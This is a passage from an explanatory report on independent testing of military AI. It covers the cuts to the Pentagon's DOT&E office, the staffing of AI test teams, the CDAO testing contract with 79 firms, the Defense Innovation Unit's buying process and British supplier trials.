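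The ratio also leaves out the contractors. Air & Space Forces Magazine put their number at 100 to 200, more than the 59 civilian posts that were cut. The ratio also treats all posts as equal, though some belong to administrators and the rest to specialists who cannot easily replace one another. The cyber unit had nearly all its posts back by January, while the land unit had 5 of its original 19. Action officers, the staff who assess individual programmes, told GAO that they had been given more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. Electronic warfare was a particular gap. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that Hegseth's reorganisation also abolished the directorate that handled emerging technologies. That directorate was presumably the part of the office closest to AI.

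Even the number of posts before the cuts is uncertain. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns*, also reporting on GAO's audit, gives 126 authorised posts, of which 106 were filled. By that count, the load has risen from 2.1 programmes per post to 3.8, an increase of more than 80 percent.

Evaluators' rank matters too. DOT&E's deputy directors had been senior executives, roughly equal in standing to a two-star general, and GAO found that their rank had helped persuade the services that DOT&E's views mattered. Hegseth abolished those posts, and action officers without supervisory rank took on the deputies' work alongside their own. They will probably find it harder to get a general to listen when they say a test is inadequate.

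### The test data that a contractor held

DOT&E relied heavily on the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a nonprofit research centre that works for the government. IDA helped oversee tests and managed the central store of the Pentagon's raw test data. In June 2025 its president, Norton Schwartz, told staff that the Pentagon had terminated all of the institute's tasks for DOT&E and that IDA could not maintain its current staffing.

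The action officers then lost access to the data store for about two months, although the legal right to all the department's data had not changed. Many officers had just inherited programmes from departed colleagues, so this was when they most needed the old results. GAO found that the office had also lost secure workspace, which made it harder to oversee classified programmes.

The way the contracts ended is also worrying, because the evaluators did not control the support their evaluations depended on. Hegseth ordered the under secretary for acquisition, the Pentagon's chief buyer, to have the contracts stopped. To use contractors again, DOT&E had to wait 60 days and submit the request for review by the deputy secretary.

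Using an outside institute is reasonable, because few people know how to test a complex weapon and IDA had gathered many of them. The Pentagon's mistake was to let its only working access to its own test records depend on a contract that somebody else could cancel. A military takes the same risk if it keeps its independent test images for the vehicle detector on a contractor's server. GAO asked Congress to consider whether the department needs its own data store.

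### The Pentagon's case for a smaller office

The Pentagon argued that DOT&E duplicated other people's work and slowed the delivery of weapons. In a press release, it promised to trust the services more, since each has its own testers, and to return DOT&E to its "statutory intent as an oversight body". In his memo, Hegseth put the saving at more than $300 million a year.

The complaint about duplication has some merit. Frank Kendall, a former Air Force Secretary who valued the office but called it burdensome, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that its scope had grown over the years and that "scaling it back might make some sense". Greg Zacharias, DOT&E's former chief scientist, predicted that the smaller office would fail, but conceded that DOT&E had done many things that aren't in the law, such as promoting new test methods.

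But the officers overseeing weapons told GAO that their workload had changed substantially, which suggests that the cuts removed more than extra duties. Their warnings deserve some caution because they have an interest in a bigger office, but the figures for posts and the interruption in data access support them.

The services' testers do much of the practical work, but they belong to the organisations that want the weapons. LaPlante doubted that the Air Force's test centre has enough clout on its own to get a problem fixed. Trusting the services more also removes the main outside check on the quality of their tests.

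GAO agreed that the changes had streamlined some processes, but its summary gives no estimate of the time saved. It also reports that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle. A December 2025 GAO audit suggests that some of the delay has a different cause. It found that Pentagon policies for the main weapons-buying routes largely failed to follow good practice, such as involving testers early and testing in repeated rounds. If testers first see a design when it is nearly finished, the faults they find are expensive to fix, however many people work at DOT&E.

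The claimed saving of $300 million a year is harder to assess. It is roughly four-fifths of the office's annual budget of about $377 million. In August 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross complained in their letter that the Pentagon had still not shown any analysis behind the cuts. Both are Democrats who oppose the reorganisation, but Roger Wicker, the Republican who chairs the Senate Armed Services Committee, had also said that it would reverse congressional policy. Three years of the claimed saving would equal about half of one percent of Golden Dome's estimated cost, so an independent office could pay for itself by slightly reducing the chance that one such project fails.

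Hegseth made a better argument in November 2025, when he announced a wider reform of weapons buying: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." Soldiers can die waiting for a system as well as from using a bad one. But a commander can compare these risks only if someone has measured how often the system fails, and Hegseth had cut the staff who check those measurements.

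GAO did not identify any system that had reached troops with an undetected fault because of the cuts. This is only mildly reassuring, because only a year had passed and the "undocumented" shortfalls GAO warned about would not appear in the records that auditors check.

### AI purchases outside the automatic remit

DOT&E must oversee major defence acquisition programmes. PolicyRisk's *Major Defense Acquisition Programs*, another annotated copy of the law, puts the current thresholds for that category at more than $1 billion for research and testing or $4.5 billion for procurement, in 2024 dollars. Before December 2025 they were about $525 million and $3 billion, in 2020 dollars. A vehicle detector would cost far less than any of these amounts.

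Several kinds of purchase fall outside the definition whatever they cost:

- software bought through the Pentagon's special route for software;
- weapons on the "middle tier", a fast track for rapid prototyping and fielding;
- certain business systems;
- highly sensitive classified programmes.

The cost thresholds don't apply to information systems either, so even a huge AI planning tool would count only if the Secretary designated it. Together, these exceptions probably cover most military AI.

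DOT&E's director can still add any programme to the oversight list, but must choose to do so and find someone to do the work. In fiscal 2024 Congress gave the office $10.6 million specifically to watch more middle-tier efforts. By February 2026 the office was overseeing 15 of about 110 such efforts. Action officers told GAO they feared that the services could use this fast track to avoid operational tests. GAO did not show that any service had done so, but it asked Congress to consider requiring some form of oversight for these programmes.

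In December 2025 Congress also used the annual defence act to exempt new software programmes from the test master plan and from the initial operational test that major weapons must pass before full production. For the new software programmes it oversees, DOT&E may no longer demand a particular test plan or require its approval before testing. In return, it gets unrestricted access to all raw test data, which the government must own, and evaluates them throughout the programme's life.

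This arrangement may suit AI better than the old one. A buyer learns little from a single large test of a model that the supplier retrains every month, while a steady flow of data could reveal drift. However, the director has lost the power to reject a weak test plan before the test. If the army never flies the detector over snow, the raw data won't show how it performs there. DOT&E can only point out the omission afterwards, and only if it has enough skilled analysts to notice it.

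The same act required the Secretary to request enough money for the director's duties, and to fund contracts with research centres such as IDA. So Congress strengthened DOT&E's claim to resources while reducing the number of programmes it must examine. But the act sets no amount, and the Secretary still decides what to request.

### Signs that independence is failing

DOT&E's experience suggests a checklist for any body that evaluates military AI. The checklist covers the five protections and the evaluator's remit, because protections do little for systems the evaluator never sees.

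| Protection | What to ask | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting line | Can the head reach the top decision-maker without going through the buyers? | Deputies lose rank, or a temporary head comes from an organisation under oversight |
| Budget and staff | Who sets the number of posts, and from what estimate of the work? | Cuts come before the estimate, then the list of programmes shrinks |
| Data | Can evaluators open the raw results today, on systems they control? | Access stops when somebody else ends a contract |
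| Duty to report | Does the legislature get the same findings as the minister, and can the public read them? | Reports arrive late or disappear |
| Protected posts | Who can remove evaluators after an unwelcome decision? | Cuts follow soon after scrutiny of a favoured project |
| Remit | Who decides which systems the evaluators examine? | Buyers choose routes that avoid testing |

Publication is the most important thing to watch at an evaluation office without a veto. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) is dated March, although the legal deadline was 31 January. Quade was still signing as a stand-in ten months after the memo. DOT&E also owed Congress a report on how the cuts had affected testing, due within 60 days of the 2026 spending act becoming law, but had not sent it by May.

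By the end of July 2026, DOT&E had removed all its annual reports from its public website. Its director, Amy Henninger, ordered the removal of 25 years of unclassified reports because other countries could use AI to find American weaknesses in them, according to Babel's *Pentagon closes access to weapons test reports*, a summary of a Bloomberg story. People with a military access card can still read them. Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) reported that Warren and Norcross demanded an explanation.

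Henninger's worry has some basis, since AI can combine scattered details that a human reader would miss. But anyone interested had years to copy the old reports, so removing them now protects fairly little. POGO, a watchdog group, points out that a separate law requires the Pentagon to post reports of this kind online. Journalists and outside engineers, whose questions helped make the services pay attention, can no longer get the findings, though members of Congress still can.

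The order of events is harder to explain innocently than any single sign. Reports can be late for ordinary reasons, and ministers sometimes have good reasons to shrink an office. But somebody who wanted a leaner test office would work out how much oversight the law requires, and how many people that takes, before making cuts. At DOT&E the cuts came in May 2025, and the office was still analysing its workload in June 2026.

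By this checklist, the AI assessment team that Congress ordered in December 2025 starts out weaker than DOT&E did. Its leader is also responsible for getting AI into use, and many of its members come from the services that buy the systems. Unlike DOT&E, it has no right to send Congress findings that the Secretary cannot edit. The team is still better than letting the unit that wants a system approve it alone.

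## Recruiting and keeping people who can test AI

Legal protection helps an evaluation team only if its members can tell a good test from a bad one. For the vehicle detector, that takes at least six kinds of expertise, and few people have more than one or two.

| Expertise | Work on the vehicle detector | Can a military rent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Statistician | Works out how many frames the test needs and how far to trust the score | Yes |
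| Machine-learning engineer | Runs the model and finds out why it makes its mistakes | Mostly, but somebody in-house must be able to check the work |
| Test designer | Chooses the terrain, weather, cameras and enemy tricks that the test covers | Partly, since outsiders may not know how drone units work |
| User from the field | Works a realistic shift with the detector | No |
| Contract lawyer | Gets the military the right to run, examine and re-test the model | For drafting, but officials must agree and enforce the terms |
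| Security tester | Tries to fool the model or tamper with it | Yes, with a security clearance |

Of the people who test AI, users are the hardest to replace with contractors. A contractor who reviews a system's detections for a week won't tire of false alarms the way an analyst does in the third month of a deployment. The military also needs to make the final decision on whether the evidence is good enough, because its own soldiers will suffer if that decision is wrong.

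Karner, Knack and colleagues (2026), in *Growing the UK’s AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security*, describe a British intelligence organisation that reviews and audits its models in-house and uses outside tools only for certain specialist tests. The intelligence agencies adopted AI early, when few outside testers existed, and already had people with the right skills. Most armed forces start with fewer people with those skills.

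### How many testers a ministry needs

Suppose, for illustration, that a defence ministry buys 40 AI systems a year and the first evaluation of each takes 10 person-weeks, or 400 person-weeks in total. Half of the systems change often enough to need a re-test every quarter, at 3 person-weeks each time, which adds 20 × 4 × 3 = 240 person-weeks a year. If each tester has about 40 weeks a year for this work after leave, training and meetings, the ministry needs (400 + 240) ÷ 40 = 16 testers.

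| Situation | Person-weeks on first evaluations | Person-weeks on re-tests | People needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic case | 400 | 240 | 16 |
| Software halves the time for each re-test | 400 | 120 | 13 |
| Software also cuts each first evaluation to 8 person-weeks | 320 | 120 | 11 |
| Second year, with the first year's systems still in use | 400 | 480 | 22 |
| Third year, with all earlier systems still in use | 400 | 720 | 28 |

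The last two rows matter most for a budget. Each year's purchases add 20 systems to re-test, so a team that was big enough in its first year must grow by six people each year after that, until the ministry starts retiring old systems.

Automation therefore saves more over time. Halving the time for each re-test saves three people in the first year and nine in the third. A test harness can score an updated detector overnight on images the team already holds, though somebody has to maintain it. First evaluations are harder to shorten because people still have to do work such as flying a drone over snow to collect new images or watching an analyst at work.

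Vacancies reduce re-testing disproportionately. If 4 of the 16 posts are empty, the other 12 people have 480 person-weeks. Their managers will probably put new purchases first, because commanders are waiting for those and nobody is waiting for a re-test. That leaves 80 person-weeks, enough for 26 of the 80 re-tests, so each changing system is re-tested about every nine months instead of every three. If the ministry filled only three posts in ten, the share that Oliverio reported for the Pentagon's Responsible AI staff, it would have about five testers, who could evaluate half of the new purchases and would have no time for re-tests.

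Staffing for the average also leaves too few testers in busy periods. In a normal quarter, ten new systems arrive and 16 people can test them. If 20 arrive in one quarter, the ministry needs 26 people for about three months. No ministry can recruit ten civil servants for three months, which is the best argument for hiring some testers on contract.

### Comparing the sources of staff

| Source | Speed | Cost | Loyalty | Conflict of interest |
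|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil servants on special pay | Slow to hire | More than ordinary salaries, often less than industry pays | Work only for the government and may stay for years | Low, apart from pressure from their own superiors |
| Uniformed specialists | Slow to train, quick to move | Military pay plus training | Committed for a fixed term, but may change posts often | Low towards suppliers, higher if their next commander wants the system |
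| Secondees and reservists from industry | Quick once a scheme exists | Low if their employer shares the cost | Short or part-time service | High if their employer sells AI to the military |
| Government laboratories and non-profit research centres | Quick if they already work for the military | Steady funding, even in quiet periods | Keep knowledge for decades | Fairly low, though they depend on their funders |
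| Contracted testers | Weeks to months | High per week, nothing when idle | Leave when the order ends | High if their firm also sells AI |

For civil servants, the main obstacle is pay. The advocacy group ARI contrasts AI industry salaries with the legal caps on pay for even senior American officials. In its January 2026 AI strategy, the Pentagon told the services to use special hiring and pay powers, but ARI found that none had published a scheme. Status may matter as well, since engineers have little reason to join a test team if they expect promotions to go to the people who build systems. One British official told Karner and colleagues that people in defence see assurance as "standing still and thinking about the problem", and value it less than delivering something.

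The US Army has created a specialist occupation for AI and machine learning, 49B, and a unit, Detachment 201, that commissions a few senior AI advisers directly as officers. ARI considers both too small for the whole force's needs. Israel can draft specialists, so it doesn't have to outbid companies for them until their service ends.

CSIS recommends that the MOD bring in experts from companies and universities for fixed terms, as in the Zig-Zag scheme that the ministry announced for finance staff in April 2026. It also proposes an AI reserve like Britain's existing cyber reserve. Secondees from AI companies know how current models fail because they recently helped build them. But a secondee who will return to a company in a year has a reason to judge its products leniently, and perhaps a rival's harshly. The ministry would have to keep secondees from evaluating either, which may rule out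 much of the work they know best.

Government laboratories and non-profit centres avoid most of this conflict because they have no product to sell. But they can run short of capacity, and Karner and colleagues warn that a shared public laboratory becomes a bottleneck if it cannot meet demand. A public laboratory may also pass work to a private company. British police asked the National Physical Laboratory for an independent test of live facial recognition, and the laboratory subcontracted a private company.

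Recent American recruitment has mainly sought people to put AI into use. The Pentagon's "War Force" offers young engineers two-year jobs (Tucker, 2026, *Pentagon recruiting new tech talent for AI implementation*). In OPM's announcement, Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, called for "patriotic forward-deployed engineers" to help carry out its AI strategy. Stanley (2026) told Congress that the central AI office could now award some contracts in as little as 45 days, which helped it bring in engineers and speed up adoption. More engineers installing AI means more systems to test, and some of these recruits would make good testers if assigned to that work.

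### The agreement with 79 testing firms

The JAIC, the Pentagon's first central AI office, tried to make it easy to hire outside firms to test AI. In February 2021 it invited firms to bid for this work and expected to choose 15 to 25 of them (Edwards, 2021). It chose 79, and announced that 44 were small businesses and 35 were large ones.

Each firm signed a blanket purchase agreement, which settles the terms in advance so that a customer can later place an order without starting a new contract. The agreement does not commit the government to buy anything. CDAO's *Test and Evaluation Services Blanket Purchase Agreement Ordering Guide* (2022) gives a ceiling of about $249.5 million on total spending between January 2022 and January 2027, and a limit of $15 million on any single order.

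Jane Pinelis, who led testing at the JAIC, told Inside Defense that "anyone in the department" would be able to order under the agreement. It also covers other federal agencies, and customers pay no fee to place an order. CDAO's flyer *Test and Evaluation Services* lists test planning, test harnesses, datasets, and tests of algorithms, whole systems, operations and users. It estimates that an order takes less than 90 days from start to finish.

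Under CDAO's rules, the unit that wants the testing must still define the work, pay for it, provide people to judge the bids, and monitor the firm that wins. It must invite all 79 firms to bid on any order above $3,500. It also fills in a worksheet on "inherently governmental functions", meaning work that only officials may do. Suppose a drone unit with no AI specialist orders a test of the vehicle detector. It might receive 20 bids and have nobody who can tell which firm proposes a good test. The central office offers experts to help with requirements, but that help depends on the office having enough of them.

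The arrangement also leaves two conflicts of interest. Since the customer pays, the colonel who promised the detector by spring can choose the firm that tests it, and that firm may hope for another order. Many of the firms also sell technology to the military. The list in Sweetspot's *CDAO AI Test and Evaluation (T&E) Blanket Purchase Agreement* includes Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, L3Harris, Scale AI and Applied Intuition. Such a firm may understand the technology very well, but it shouldn't test its own product or a competitor's. With 79 firms to choose from, a customer can probably find one with no stake in the result, as long as someone checks for these conflicts.

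It is hard to tell how much the government has ordered. *Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) Test And Evaluation (T&E)*, a page on the contract-tracking site HigherGov, showed $0 for the whole agreement when 65 percent of the ordering period had passed. The site's page for Scale AI's share, *W52P1J22A0073*, also shows no orders. HigherGov listed none for a second holder, the small consulting firm BCMC, when 70 percent of the period had passed.

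The overall figure for testing may be incomplete or out of date, though. HigherGov's *Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) AI Data Readiness* also showed $0 for a sister agreement the JAIC set up for preparing AI data, but the site's later page for one holder of that agreement, *W52P1J22G0174*, lists $12.7 million in orders to Bytecubed. The records of two firms are also weak evidence about the other 77. It seems likely that the testing agreement was lightly used, but the evidence doesn't show that nobody ever ordered a test.

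The agreement is still open. According to Tradewinds' official page, *Test and Evaluation (T&E) Services Blanket Purchase Agreement (BPA)*, the government reviewed its needs and admitted no new firms in fiscal 2025. This is only weak evidence of low demand, because the government made the same decision about the data agreement.

At least one large customer, the Army, hired testers outside the agreement. In 2022 it gave MORSECORP, one of the 79 firms, a $44.9 million contract for advanced testing of AI algorithms, according to Defense Daily. That is about three times the limit for one order under the agreement, which may be why the Army didn't use it. If so, the agreement suited customers with small jobs, who were the least likely to have staff who could write a specification and judge the bids.

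Uncertain orders also discourage the firms from preparing. British interviewees told Karner and colleagues that companies hesitate to offer AI assurance when they don't know whether a project will outlast its pilot. A firm can hardly justify hiring three specialists in drone imagery for a place on a list of 79 with no promised income. The ministry in the staffing example might not find the ten extra testers it needs for a busy quarter. A small guaranteed order each year would cost more in quiet periods but keep those people available.

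### The AI workforce the Pentagon could not identify

A ministry must know how many AI testers it has before it can work out how many more to recruit. In December 2023 GAO found that the Pentagon could not fully identify who belonged to its AI workforce or which posts needed AI skills. The department had written descriptions of AI jobs and listed some occupations that do the work, such as computer scientists. But it had not told anyone to finish the task by tagging those jobs in its personnel databases, setting up a qualification programme and updating its guidance. Without the tags, it could not reliably forecast how many more people it would need.

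GAO made three recommendations. Two, on assigning responsibility and setting a timeline, remain open. In its August 2024 plan, the Pentagon promised to tag the jobs by September 2026, a date that has now passed, and to finish the steps for assigning responsibility by the end of March 2027, but it warned that it needed more money. GAO counts the third recommendation as partly addressed because the Pentagon aligned some of its workforce plans but still uses terms such as "innovation workforce" and "digital talent" inconsistently. The inconsistency matters because two offices that define the workforce differently cannot combine their vacancy counts.

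In 2025 the Pentagon cut its civilian staff before it had finished counting its AI staff, so it had no complete list from which to work out whom it most needed to keep. It let most civilians resign and keep their pay until the end of September. MeriTalk, citing GAO, reports that across all occupations the department approved about 53,200 of these resignations and, because of a hiring freeze, hired about 59,500 fewer civilians that year than in recent years. The offer probably appealed most to people who could quickly find another job, such as machine-learning engineers. In a 2026 report, GAO recommended a plan for sharing what the department had learned from the reductions, and the Pentagon agreed.

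The central AI office lost many of its leaders. DefenseScoop's *CDAO's future uncertain as slew of top leaders and tech staffers depart* named several who had left by spring 2025, including Bonnie Evangelista, the acting deputy for acquisitions and assurance. One official said the office was "clearly in crisis". Another replied that many of the changes matched staff better to the office's functions. Twelve people in the Defense Digital Service, a team of software specialists inside the office, asked to resign, including the director, and the team's last two members were also leaving, according to SOFX. Douglas Matty, who became head of the office in April 2025, left that December to work on the Golden Dome missile defence project (DefenseScoop, 2025). He was the third permanent head to leave in about two years.

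None of these sources gives the number of testers who left. The clearest account of the effects concerns Advana, the office's data platform. In Defense One's *Pentagon reductions set back critical AI-data platform* (2025), a defence official put staff turnover at close to 60 percent and the cut in contracted staff at 80 percent. Upgrades were repeatedly delayed. Outsiders could not easily take over, because the work required knowing where each agency kept its data and how to get a new data source through months of security checks. The Pentagon called claims of dysfunction "unfounded", and a person familiar with the contracts attributed the loss of contractors to normal changes between contracts.

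If the official's figures are right, using contractors did not protect Advana, which lost employees and contractors at about the same time. Hegseth's May 2025 memo likewise cut DOT&E's civilian posts and ended its contractor support. Contractors can cover a busy quarter, but they offer little protection against political cuts because the same minister can usually remove both groups. To keep working after such cuts, a team also needs written test procedures, so that whoever remains can repeat last year's test.

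### Training British buyers to judge the testers

Britain is putting much of its early effort into the people who sign contracts. Commercial X, a branch of the MOD that buys new technology, worked with the Defence AI Centre on a training package called "How to buy AI". It also runs a specialist skills programme for commercial officers, whose first recruits joined in March 2025. The Defence AI Centre is building a Defence AI Skills Framework around five types of AI worker, and plans to appoint a head of profession to manage recruitment, retention and careers. CSIS, which describes these schemes, wants the MOD to add AI procurement officers as a separate type, with a certificate that they must renew.

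A US House draft of the 2027 defence act would require civilian acquisition staff to stay proficient in digital and AI skills, according to ARI.

A short course can teach a contracts officer to ask who controlled the test images and to recognize when to call an expert, though it won't make the officer a statistician. This matters in a three-month purchase, where the army may lose its right to re-test if nobody asks the right question. The training does little to ease the shortage of testers, which the MOD's senior AI officers had named as their main difficulty.

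The Ministry of Defence (MOD) relies partly on outside firms for AI assurance. Karner and colleagues interviewed 15 people and groups from government and industry between August and October 2025. Interviewees described AI assurance in defence as "nascent", with "pockets of excellence", and several called outside help critical because the MOD lacked the skills and resources to do everything itself. Some thought renting test facilities was cheaper than building them, at least in the short term. Others preferred in-house work because it used existing processes and avoided the slow vetting of new companies. The sample is small. Because the study aimed to help the assurance market grow, its findings on that market's weaknesses are more persuasive than its other findings.

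The most serious weakness is that Britain has no certification scheme for firms that test AI. Officials told Karner and colleagues that they struggle to judge whether a firm's work is good, or even which kind of test they need. Secrecy also limits which firms they can use, and police forces tend to return to the same few companies that already have clearance. One government interviewee wanted officials to set the criteria and pass marks, companies to test against them, and the government to check the finished system, either directly or through another firm.

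That plan still needs people in government who can recognise a poor test. Until certificates exist, they could give each firm a vehicle detector with a known fault, such as one trained without any images of snow, and the ministry could hire only firms that find the fault.

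## Comparing suppliers before signing a contract

A test team has the most influence while several suppliers are still competing for the contract. The army can then ask each supplier to run its vehicle detector on the same footage, and a firm that refuses may lose the sale. After the army signs with one supplier, testing can only show how good that choice was.

Bowne (2023), in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts*, interviewed 15 senior people at American AI firms for a doctoral thesis that went online in 2025. Many of them believed that the Pentagon had awarded some contracts to the firms with the best marketing, because its officials knew too little about AI to recognise the best technology.

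Bowne, a military lawyer, invited 370 firms to answer a survey. 111 completed it and 58 volunteered for an interview, from which Bowne picked 15 that varied in size, location and experience of defence work. Eleven interviewees were top executives, and three worked for firms with no Pentagon business. The sample was not random, and Bowne warns against generalising from the survey to the whole industry. The interviews also appear to be more than five years old, since Bowne was writing about them in February 2021. A more serious problem is that losing bidders would rather blame the winner's marketing than their own product, and Bowne did not compare the winning and losing products.

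All the interviewees thought that pilots, demonstrations and prototypes worked better than written proposals for both buyers and sellers, and this remedy is more persuasive than their complaint. One firm that was new to defence had beaten a major contractor in a demonstration on synthetic data, which is artificial data made to resemble real data. The firm entered only because the agency was going to judge a demonstration, and its executive doubted that it could have won with a written proposal.

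That demonstration was useful because the agency supplied the data. A firm using its own footage can choose scenes that suit its detector, such as those shot in sunny weather.

### How the Defense Innovation Unit buys

The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) has used a fast competitive procedure since 2016 to bring commercial technology into the American forces. The procedure leads to an "other transaction agreement", which is exempt from most federal purchasing rules. DIU's *Commercial Solutions Opening* (2026) contains the current rules, and GAO's *Defense Innovation Unit* (2025) describes the steps before and after the competition.

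Suppose the army brings DIU its problem with drone video. DIU's staff check that companies already sell something suitable, then post a broad description of the problem for about ten working days. Such a notice can attract from 5 to more than 100 responses, according to the Canadian Commercial Corporation's *How to work with U.S. DoD’s Defense Innovation Unit (DIU)*.

| Step | What the firm provides | Who judges | What they look at |
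|---|---|---|---|
| Problem statement | Nothing yet | DIU and the military partner | Whether a commercial product could solve the problem |
| Solution brief | About 5 pages or 15 slides | DIU | Relevance, originality, technical merit and feasibility |
| Pitch | A presentation of about an hour, with questions | DIU and the military partner | The same, plus the firm's finances, rough price, schedule and limits on the government's use of its intellectual property |
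| Full proposal | A work plan and a price | DIU's subject experts; an agreements officer negotiates and signs | Whether the plan is sound, the price fair and the project legally a prototype |
| Paid prototype | A working system, usually within 12 to 24 months | The Pentagon, under the terms of the agreement | Whether the prototype succeeded |
| Production | The finished product in quantity | The part of the military that will pay for it | Whether it wants the product and has the money |

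The army could pay for a prototype without having seen the detector work. DIU holds a demonstration at the pitch stage only if the original notice requires one. Otherwise, firms describe their products in a brief, which must also cover their fundraising and their plans for selling to the market. It is reasonable to cover these topics, since the army needs a supplier that stays in business, but doing so favours firms that present themselves well.

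DIU also judges each brief and pitch on its own merits, not against the others. This saves time and suits a broad problem that firms may solve in different ways. However, it means the unit may never run two rival detectors on the same images.

DIU relies mainly on its staff, many of whom have worked in both the military and the technology industry, to avoid being swayed by a good salesperson. One of its AI projects, Harmonious Rook, used commercially available data to look for interference with satellite navigation. The project's military partner told GAO that it would have struggled to pick the right supplier without DIU because the industry was changing so fast.

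The army first learns how the product behaves during the paid prototype. DIU can pay several firms to build prototypes, but these may not be comparable. Three of the four Harmonious Rook agreements were for different prototypes that met the needs of different customers. To compare two vehicle detectors, the army would have to give both firms the same task and score both products on images that neither firm had seen, using a test harness like the one the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center used.

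If a firm wins the prototype work through a competition and the prototype succeeds, the Pentagon may buy the product in quantity without holding another competition. That rule attracts firms, since few would build a prototype if they then had to compete again. But the prototype stage may be the last time anyone compares the detector with an alternative, so the army should decide beforehand what counts as success and which images it will use to test the detector.

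### Worksheets for the supplier and the buyer

In November 2021 DIU published Responsible AI Guidelines for its own projects. They are worksheets with questions for the supplier, the military partner and DIU's programme manager during planning, development and deployment. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *DIU Issues Step-by-Step Guidelines for Defense Stakeholders to Responsibly Use AI*, the questions cover who might use the technology, whom it might harm and how, and how to avoid that harm. For the vehicle detector, the army might have to explain what would happen to a farmer whose tractor the model mistook for a military truck. The supplier would have to explain how it measures such mistakes and plans to reduce them.

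Eleven suppliers tried the worksheets in 2022, and the Defense Innovation Unit's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence 2022 in Review* describes the difficulties. Several suppliers' first answers were too short for anyone to judge whether the project followed the guidelines. DIU suggested allowing two to six hours for each worksheet, and more for risky projects. One supplier didn't want to explain how it checked for bias, in case the answer gave away its algorithm. DIU settled the matter by promising confidentiality and asking for the measurements the supplier used, not its source code.

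In many cases, the buyers also lacked the people and tools to monitor a product after delivery, so they relied on the supplier to monitor itself. They rarely set aside money for monitoring. DIU's reviewers knew of no case in which the Pentagon had audited an AI system already in use.

DIU noticed that firms that understood the guidelines well also tended to do better overall, and recommended considering this when choosing suppliers. Eleven firms are too few to establish such a pattern, and DIU published no figures for it. As of March 2026, the standard criteria for briefs and pitches do not include responsible AI, although DIU can add criteria for a particular project. A firm can also fill in a worksheet well simply because it has good writers. Before a purchase, worksheets are probably most useful for helping testers decide which mistakes to look for.

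### What became of 450 prototypes

DIU made 450 prototype awards between fiscal years 2016 and 2023, worth about $1.7 billion. It told GAO that 62 of them had led to production deals with a combined ceiling of more than $5.5 billion. That is 14 percent of the awards, but DIU prefers to count projects. About 51 percent of projects with at least one finished prototype had reached production. The project figure is fairer, because some of the 450 prototypes were unfinished and many projects had funded several prototypes.

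Neither figure shows how many prototypes worked. DIU officials pointed out that a good prototype may never reach production because the programme it was meant for can't find long-term funding. The Navy finished testing two small underwater drones in 2019 and did not award a production contract for either until 2023. A production contract shows that someone was willing to pay for the product. That is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that the product is reliable. DIU's military partners provided more than 90 percent of the money for the prototypes, so the people who wanted the products at least had a reason to care about the cost.

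GAO found that the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) had set itself five performance goals before 2023. Only two had measurable targets, both for speed. DIU aimed to award a prototype within 60 to 90 days of receiving a firm's proposal and to complete it within 12 to 24 months. It missed the first target on 85 percent of its awards, which took about 172 days on average. Officials kept the target as an ideal, and DIU still tells firms on its website that it often makes awards within 60 to 90 days.

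The other goals concerned money from partners, the number of new or small suppliers, and the number of products that reached the forces. None measured whether a product did in the field what its supplier had promised. In August 2023, DIU turned to the military's most urgent problems on a larger scale. It planned to set new measures within six months but had none by September 2024. GAO made six recommendations, including that DIU set measurable goals, and DIU agreed to them all. In May 2025, DIU promised targets in time for its assessment of fiscal 2026, but all six recommendations were still open in late 2025.

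### The unit in 2026

DIU's leadership has changed three times since the audit. Its director, Doug Beck, resigned in August 2025 (Albon 2025, *Defense Innovation Unit head Doug Beck resigns*). Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, ran DIU until Owen West took over in the spring of 2026. In October West went on leave to run a drone programme, and his deputy, Travis Metz, became acting director.

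Accounts of DIU's reporting line also conflict. Michael (2026) told Congress in May that the Pentagon had realigned DIU "under my leadership". However, *Travis Metz to lead DIU as Owen West takes 'leave of absence'* (Vincent, 2026) cites an official who said Metz reports directly to the Secretary of Defense, as Congress required in 2023.

In July West cut DIU's seven technology groups to three. The new groups cover drones and autonomous warfare, "kill webs" that link sensors to weapons, and technologies that could bring very large gains in price, speed or capability. AI no longer has its own group and is meant to be part of all the work, according to DefenseScoop's *DIU reshaping its tech priorities and portfolio teams under new leadership*. The change could put an AI specialist on every project that needs one, or it could scatter the people the Harmonious Rook partner relied on, and nobody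 outside DIU can yet tell which has happened.

In *Prepared Remarks by Owen West*, his testimony to Congress, West (2026) promised that DIU would "measure everything" but gave no targets. He did describe a direct comparison of suppliers, the Drone Dominance Program, which plans to spend $1.1 billion over 18 months. Drone makers compete in four rounds, called "Gauntlets", each calling for better drones in larger numbers at lower prices. Military operators designed the competition and chose the winners. Operators can tell quickly whether a drone is awkward to fly or keeps losing its signal. They are less likely to notice that its software misses one type of vehicle in twenty flights, so a similar contest for AI models would also need statisticians.

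West also said that the Pentagon had made DIU's procedure the default way to buy software. Many more offices will therefore use it, most of them without DIU's specialists. These offices will get the short briefs and quick awards, but they may have nobody who can question a supplier during the pitch.

### Two British trials

The UK Ministry of Defence (MOD) has gone further in testing rival products before it buys. Its first independent side-by-side test of AI models from several suppliers was for the Royal Navy, with help from Advai, a British company that tests AI, and the Accelerated Capability Environment (ACE), a Home Office unit that works on the public sector's data problems. The only account of this test is a sentence or two in the MOD's *Launching the AI Model Arena*, which doesn't give the number of models, their scores or the winner. The MOD liked the method enough to build on it,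 but outsiders can't judge how well it worked.

The Accelerated Capability Environment (ACE) describes a second trial in more detail in *Securing UK waters by increasing maritime awareness*. The Joint Maritime Security Centre watches British coastal waters with radar, ships' identification signals and other sensors. One fishing boat can appear on the operators' screens as several tracks. The centre wanted software that would recognise these as one boat, and it asked ACE to manage further trials with an existing supplier. ACE persuaded the centre to look at other suppliers first.

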